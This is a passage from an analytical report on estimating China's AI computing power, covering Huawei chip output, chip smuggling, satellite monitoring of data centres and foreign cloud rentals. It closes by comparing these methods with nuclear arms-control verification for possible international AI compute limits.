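Epoch took its figure largely from SemiAnalysis, whose estimate it preferred because it was more detailed than the others. Epoch's figure therefore adds little independent evidence. Epoch converts it to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000.

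SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates chip production from factory capacity. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, on silicon wafers. An analyst estimates how many wafers SMIC allots to Ascend dies, then multiplies by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch, a process that yields 70 percent for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same rule, the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C would yield about 18 percent, and the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950, about 35 percent. An outsider who misjudged the defect rate could easily be wrong about yield by a factor of two.

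Yield probably doesn't explain the fourfold gap between Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's estimates. You et al. suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory inside. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", which fits this reading, but he did not define the term. His department also runs the export controls, and a low figure made them look effective. But he told the same hearing that China was catching up quickly.

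Epoch bases its 2026 estimate on the supply of memory, because Huawei is shorter of memory than of silicon. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. Making the earlier Ascend chips would have used about 7.6 million, including losses in packaging. Each 910C needs eight stacks and one package in five fails, so the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 chips.

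| Memory used in 2026 | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

Epoch estimates this output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch notes that the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations. The match is limited support for the estimate, because the largest row in the table comes from another press report of Huawei's plans.

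The rows for smuggled memory rest on the least evidence. Epoch looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly sell restricted memory to China, treated any revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result speculative.

The table also shows how Kessler's definition could again produce a low number. Huawei may make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them would contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

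### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security in Washington extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS, June 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for training that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

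Epoch's April 2026 estimate extends the count through 2025 and looks at both the export and import sides of the trade. For the export side, researchers listed every alleged diversion they could find in indictments and news reports, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

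Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000. In the first, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is an inference that the other 50,000 went to China. Most of the allegations on Epoch's list had not been proven in court when Epoch published it.

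The scaling factor matters even more. Epoch assumes that outsiders detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute, with a central value of 25 percent. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the total eightfold. Epoch chose the central value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a middleman. This gave a median of 700,000, and combining the two methods gave 660,000.

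The agreement between the two sides is encouraging but limited, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence and Epoch took much of its seller model from CNAS. A separate ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch and ChinaTalk differ by 23 percent on the number of smuggled chips but by 47 percent on computing power, because Epoch thinks more of the chips in 2025 came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

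Trade statistics are another source of evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch published this comparison in September 2026 and found it consistent with smuggling. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers with as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those may be chips that prosecutors and reporters had already found, and part of the difference could come from customs offices classifying or valuing goods differently.

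None of these estimates covers 2026. In December senators were still pressing Jensen Huang of Nvidia about how many of the company's chips might have reached China, as described by McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### From cooling units to chips

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate each unit's cooling capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to almost the same figure.

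Misidentifying equipment can ruin a power estimate. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. American permits often expose such errors, but Epoch has fewer permits to check in other countries. Substations, which supply the electricity, can provide a second estimate of power, but in China they are often inside a building.

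The best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, examined for Epoch in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

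By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One satellite image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured ghost images of the fans, which appear when the blades move between the satellite's recordings of each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* attributes 170 megawatts to these three buildings. This is less than their cooling could support because Epoch assumes that only 76 percent of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

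An image cannot show which chips are inside a building. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from the owner and the date, assuming that Huawei would install its own chips and would have sold them about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for other equipment.

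The next table repeats the calculation for the three buildings with a low and a high value at each step. The cooling range uses the factor of 1.4 within which Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall. The low and high values for rack occupancy and power per chip are illustrative, as is the whole software row.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment the cooling could support (MW) | 160 | 224 | 314 |
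| Share of racks in use | 60% | 76% | 90% |
| Power for computing equipment in use (MW) | 96 | 170 | 282 |
| Power per chip (kW) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **Ascend chips** | **56,000** | **113,000** | **217,000** |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| **H100-equivalents on paper** | **37,000** | **81,000** | **176,000** |
| Performance kept after weaker software | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| **Usable H100-equivalents** | **22,000** | **65,000** | **176,000** |

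The low value for computing power per chip is based on a quarter of the chips being 910Bs, and the high value on all of them being 910Cs with the top published speed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives a speed close to that top figure: 300 petaflops for a system of 384 chips, or 0.79 of an H100 per chip.

The high result is eight times the low one, although no single step varies by more than a factor of two. Errors in different steps would partly cancel, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end. Epoch's 90 percent range for rated computing power is 36,000 to 141,000. The table has a software row because Huawei's programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to perform below their H100-equivalent rating in real use, but there is no public measurement of the shortfall.

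Knowing the owner kept the uncertainty about chip type small. If analysts could not tell whether a building held Huawei's 910C or Nvidia's B200, which counts as 2.5 H100s, their estimate of computing power per chip would vary more than threefold. AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the type, number or power use of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images cannot show the chips but argues that they are useful for checking construction and estimating broad capacity. The Horinger case supports both views, because images established which buildings were working but the chip count depended on sales data.

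Analysts also can learn little about China's total compute from a careful study of one site. Horinger is among the largest AI data centres in China, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents are only about 4 percent of the national total for the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent), and most of the entries are American. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned projects.

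### Filings, tenders and plans

Documents can reveal projects before there is anything to photograph. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to report that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in the country's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang. These were only plans, and the firms had no legal way to buy the chips.

Later work suggests that no single Xinjiang campus with most of the planned chips had opened by late 2026. After a broad search of China's main data-centre regions, Cottier and Bye named only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and the other at Wuhu in Anhui. The Xinjiang campus would have been similar in size. However, they did not claim to have found every site, and the chips could be spread over many smaller ones.

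Documents are more reliable for buildings that already exist. A local government announced that Huawei's fourth building at Horinger completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch allowed three months for installing servers and expects the building to open in late December, which would bring the campus's capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 141,000 for early 2028, based partly on a report that the next building can hold 100,000 chips.

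Outsiders have even less information about many projects. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* described a roughly one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The information came from unnamed people familiar with the project. The site may not begin even partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tried to map the whole industry for SemiAnalysis in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. They wrote that earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15. Capacity is hard to estimate partly because the largest tenant files no annual report with US regulators and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

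That total covers data centres of every kind. If all 24 gigawatts supported as many chips per gigawatt as Horinger does, China would have more than 11 million H100-equivalents, about six times the total from chip estimates. Most of the capacity must therefore serve ordinary computing or be unused. National power capacity gives only a very loose upper limit on AI compute.

### Chips outside China

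Counts of chips in China leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts can learn little about these rentals from photographs, because a data centre in Malaysia looks the same whoever its customers are. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's computing power from foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total output for that year.

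*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries to set upper and lower limits instead. It starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that their owners do not rent out, which leaves a ceiling of about 9 million. The floor comes from rental deals that journalists have confirmed. The ceiling is nine times the figure for 2026 because it assumes, as an extreme case, that Chinese firms rent every chip on the market.

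US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to block restricted Chinese firms from using advanced chips remotely (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). It is an interim final rule (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). The forecast for 2027 predates the rule and may now be too high. The rule could also make the remaining use harder to trace, since customers who evade it will have a reason to hide their identities by renting through intermediaries.

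### Where the estimates differ most

Published estimates of data-centre capacity differ the most, by a factor of 15 according to SemiAnalysis, probably partly because they mix planned, built and occupied space. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output have the next largest gap, a factor of four, which may be mostly due to different definitions of output. If so, better evidence would not reconcile the two figures, but the Commerce Department might be able to by explaining what it counted.

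Central estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 are close, at about 136,000 from CNAS and 169,000 from Epoch, but CNAS's 90 percent range runs from 17,000 to 772,000. The estimates agree because the researchers used the same method and much of the same evidence, so the width of the range is a better guide to how much they know than the agreement is.

Estimates of the national total can also differ depending on whether they count chips inside China, chips that Chinese companies own, or chips that those companies can use. By Epoch's figures, chips inside China amounted to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding the reported million in foreign clouds would raise the usable amount by about half without changing the amount inside China.

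## What the nuclear record implies for estimates of AI compute

Some analysts who monitor Chinese missile silos now monitor data centres too. The Federation of American Scientists has published a study of how to interpret satellite images of data centres, and Matt Korda, who co-writes the Nuclear Notebook, contributed to it. In both cases, an analyst sees a building, infers what is inside, and checks that estimate against the supply of scarce inputs and against what officials or companies say. Each of these inferences works differently for chips than for warheads.

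### Data centres and silos

Each of China's new silos holds at most one missile, but with the lid closed, a loaded silo looks the same from above as an empty one. The contents of a data centre vary far more, but analysts can use its cooling equipment to estimate how much power it could use and sometimes to tell whether it is running, as at Huawei's Horinger campus. They can therefore tell more easily whether a data centre is in use than whether a silo is loaded. Estimates of power use are still rough. For Colossus, a data centre in Memphis run by the American company xAI, the cooling equipment implies 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300.

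Finding an unknown site is harder. The federation considers satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centres and better for following their construction, when the foundations can show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. At Yumen, analysts could look for a standard dome in an empty desert, but a data hall is a large, flat-roofed building that can look like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units and generators instead of loading bays.

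The nuclear analogy fails when analysts try to infer a site's purpose from its contents. A warhead has one function, but the same chips can train a new AI model or serve customers of an old one. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images can show the rough scale of a data centre but not what it computes. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who rents it. The closest nuclear parallel is the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so outsiders have to guess what share have a nuclear role. Every AI chip is similarly dual-capable, and its owner can switch it to another task without changing anything a camera could see.

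### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips, like plutonium, come from very few plants. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate an upper limit on AI compute much as they do for warheads.

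The ceiling is more informative for chips than for warheads. China left some of its plutonium unused for decades, but a company that buys AI chips has a strong reason to use them at once, because they soon lose value as newer ones come out. The number of chips supplied should therefore be fairly close to the number in use.

Outsiders can also use sales data to work out where most leading AI chips went, which they cannot do for China's warheads. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

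A million chips is a loose limit for one country, though. China's estimated total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to only 1.9 million H100s, and a third of that comes from a guess about smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, since such plants are too large and complex. But outsiders can get the total wrong even when they know where the factories are. They know where SMIC makes Huawei's chips, and their estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 still differ fourfold.

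Outsiders don't know whether a Chinese warhead contains 2 kg of plutonium or 6, but the amount in a given design stays the same. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers improve their algorithms. Even an accurate count of chips therefore becomes a poorer guide to capability unless analysts adjust for those improvements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a training run could stay within a compute limit and still produce the capability that the limit was meant to prevent.

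### What companies announce

Chinese officials describe their arsenal as minimal, whereas companies that build data centres tend to exaggerate. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from 3 April showing unfinished foundations. The steel frame was nearing completion only in August, although the announcement may have referred to something else. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

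Images can also expose activity that a company has not disclosed. Aerial photographs of Colossus in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but the permits available to xAI covered 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

An agreement to limit compute would change these incentives. A government over the limit would want to appear to have fewer chips, and could tell its companies to stop publishing the plans, tenders and filings that analysts now rely on. The accuracy of today's compute estimates is therefore a poor guide to how well outsiders could check compliance with a limit, because they would be working under the kind of secrecy that analysts of China's warheads have always faced.

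### Sales records and ordinary buildings

Commercial records are chip analysts' clearest advantage. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It also found 50 export shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities and institutes paid, those shipments would contain about 440 chips.

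Even so, the two groups total about 500 chips, less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling if each chip counts as one H100. Records like these can prove that smuggling happens and identify the companies involved, but any estimate of the total still depends on an assumption about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

Chips are also easier to disperse than silos. China's estimated AI compute would fit in about 190 buildings with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and smaller sites blend in with their surroundings. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which come partly from a survey of American commercial buildings.

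| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How common the equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers at 3% of all buildings, including hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of all buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. They rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

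The perfect score above 10 MW is a hit rate, so it does not show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake. If a country had a million buildings of up to 18,500 square metres and 3 percent had cooling towers, analysts would start with 30,000 candidates. They could discard most by keeping only small buildings with unusually large cooling plants, but even a low error rate would leave many to check. Electricity records could help, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An outsider would also need the utilities' cooperation to see the records.

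Chips resemble stored warheads more than silos because they are compact and their owner can move them. Unlike warheads, chips need power and cooling to be useful. A concealed warhead, if maintained, also stays useful for much longer than a concealed chip, which newer models outperform within a few years.

### The cost of a one-year delay

China's arsenal grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 in 2026. If it grew at a constant rate, it doubled about every 6.4 years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The table shows how far out of date a count would be at each rate.

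| | Chinese warheads | AI chip sales worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6.4 years | 9 months |
| Growth in one year | 11% | 152% |
| Error in a figure one year old | 10% too low | 60% too low |
| Delay that causes a 10% error | About one year | About six weeks |

The warhead figure is a total, while the chip figure measures new sales. If sales had always grown at this rate and every chip were still in use, total compute would grow at the same rate, and chips sold in the past year would provide 60 percent of it.

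China's own total has probably grown more slowly. On Epoch's figures, Huawei's output in 2026 would add 880,000 H100-equivalents to the 1.9 million China had at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, the year-old total would be about 32 percent too low, before counting any imports or smuggled chips. That is about three times the corresponding error for warheads.

A delay also distorts comparisons between countries. American chip companies report their sales every quarter, while evidence of smuggling into China may emerge only with an indictment years later. An analyst who compares current American figures with old Chinese ones will overstate the American lead.

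Construction gives some warning of both missile silos and data centres. Analysts found the Yumen silo field about 15 months after work began and still had years to watch it. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time to build a data centre at 18 to 30 months, so the same delay would leave between 3 and 15 months before it opened. If a company put chips in an existing building or rented them abroad, there might be no construction to see.

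### Research on verifying AI agreements

Much of the research on monitoring compute concerns possible international agreements to limit advanced AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed nuclear treaties to see which methods of checking compliance had worked. It found no known major failures in the strongest systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and banning tests. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, most notably when international inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

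This record is encouraging but thin. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, but the count excludes any that went undetected. Baker's optimism about AI also depends on the rules covering only training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and on mechanisms built into the chips reporting how they had been used. Governments would also need to prepare by developing inspection methods that protect secrets and by setting up a limited system they could later expand.

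Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal verification methods did not yet exist, but argued that physical inspection of data centres could often take their place. This would require strong political will, as would opening Chinese and American nuclear sites.

Harack and colleagues chose assumptions that made verification hard. They assumed developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work too. They judged that, under these assumptions, governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They proposed monitoring devices on network equipment and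 a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, to check records without exposing them.

They gave outside monitoring, including spying, only a supporting role in catching false declarations. A government that discovers a violation may keep quiet to protect its sources, as American officials may have done about the silo fields before the public discoveries of 2021.

### How large a project could China hide?

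Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They give no probability that such sites exist and describe the range of possibilities under active concealment as very uncertain.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether AI compute could be hidden underwater. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 to 200 megawatts, which undersea cables could easily supply, and seawater would cool it. But the largest capsule Microsoft tested on the seabed drew only 240 kilowatts, so the cluster would need more than 600 capsules of that size.

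Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians could not reach a sealed capsule to replace a part. Analysts would also have a good chance of noticing the work at the few shipyards that can build such vessels, or of tracking the perhaps 20 to 30 suitable cable ships. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites or disguised industrial buildings a more likely way to evade an agreement.

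The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, estimated with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detecting the covert project later. The analysis, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the two countries agree to control AI chips and that China begins diverting some of them a year beforehand.

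Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a similar estimate, phrased more reassuringly, that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. But the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by early 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent could exceed China's total estimated compute at the end of 2025. The forecasters think a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, partly because everyone else would have far more compute. One commenter asked what would stop the project from rediscovering better algorithms on its own. The forecasters acknowledge that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their estimate also depends on customer records and joint audits, so it is of little use for judging what outsiders could find without an agreement.

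### Are outside estimates enough?

Harack and colleagues note that every agreement to control nuclear weapons before 1987 depended on each side observing the other from outside, by its own means. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads. Governments could likewise set an AI limit high enough that only a large, visible site could break it.

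Proposed limits on the total number of operations in a training run vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list four, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The next table shows how long H100 clusters of different sizes would take to reach three of these limits if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
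|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Outside monitoring could plausibly help enforce the highest limit. To exceed it within a year, a country would need nearly 100,000 chips, and a single site of that size would be hard to hide. Outside monitoring would be of little use for the lowest limit, because a cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably could exceed it in a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes the lowest limit, therefore relies on tracking the chips themselves and calls for monitoring clusters with as few as 16 H100s.

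Even the high limit depends on the chips being in one place. If Harack and colleagues are right to assume that developers can split training efficiently, 100 sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one large cluster, and satellites might miss them all. Outsiders would then have to rely on estimates of China's total supply. For the end of 2025, uncertainty about smuggling alone gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. With that range, outsiders could not have told whether China was respecting a limit of 2 million, but they could probably have ruled out a total of 10 million.

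Critics of outside estimates expect them to exaggerate some build-ups and miss others, and the nuclear record contains both errors. American analysts imagined hundreds of Soviet ICBMs during the missile gap and failed to notice China's first nuclear missiles after their deployment. An analyst could repeat the first error by counting all of China's data-centre capacity as AI compute, which would give about six times the estimate based on chip supply. The same analyst could also miss a real build-up in rented or scattered facilities.

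Declarations would reduce both errors because analysts could check each discovery against them. At present, if analysts find an unknown data centre in China, they learn only that the total may be slightly higher than their estimate. If China had declared all its sites, one undeclared cluster would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors could visit a suspicious building to find out whether it was a cryptocurrency mine. Outside monitoring would still be necessary because inspectors need to know where else to look, as Baker's account of missed nuclear sites shows.

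Outside estimates are good enough for checking a limit on AI compute only if the limit is far above a country's likely holdings and small clusters could not break it. They are also good enough for watching the construction of very large sites. The faster compute grows, the wider the margin between the limit and current holdings has to be.

Daley argues that inspectors who check how chips are used could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise compute and which sites do military work. Restricting their access would leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of an agreement could use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty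 they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.
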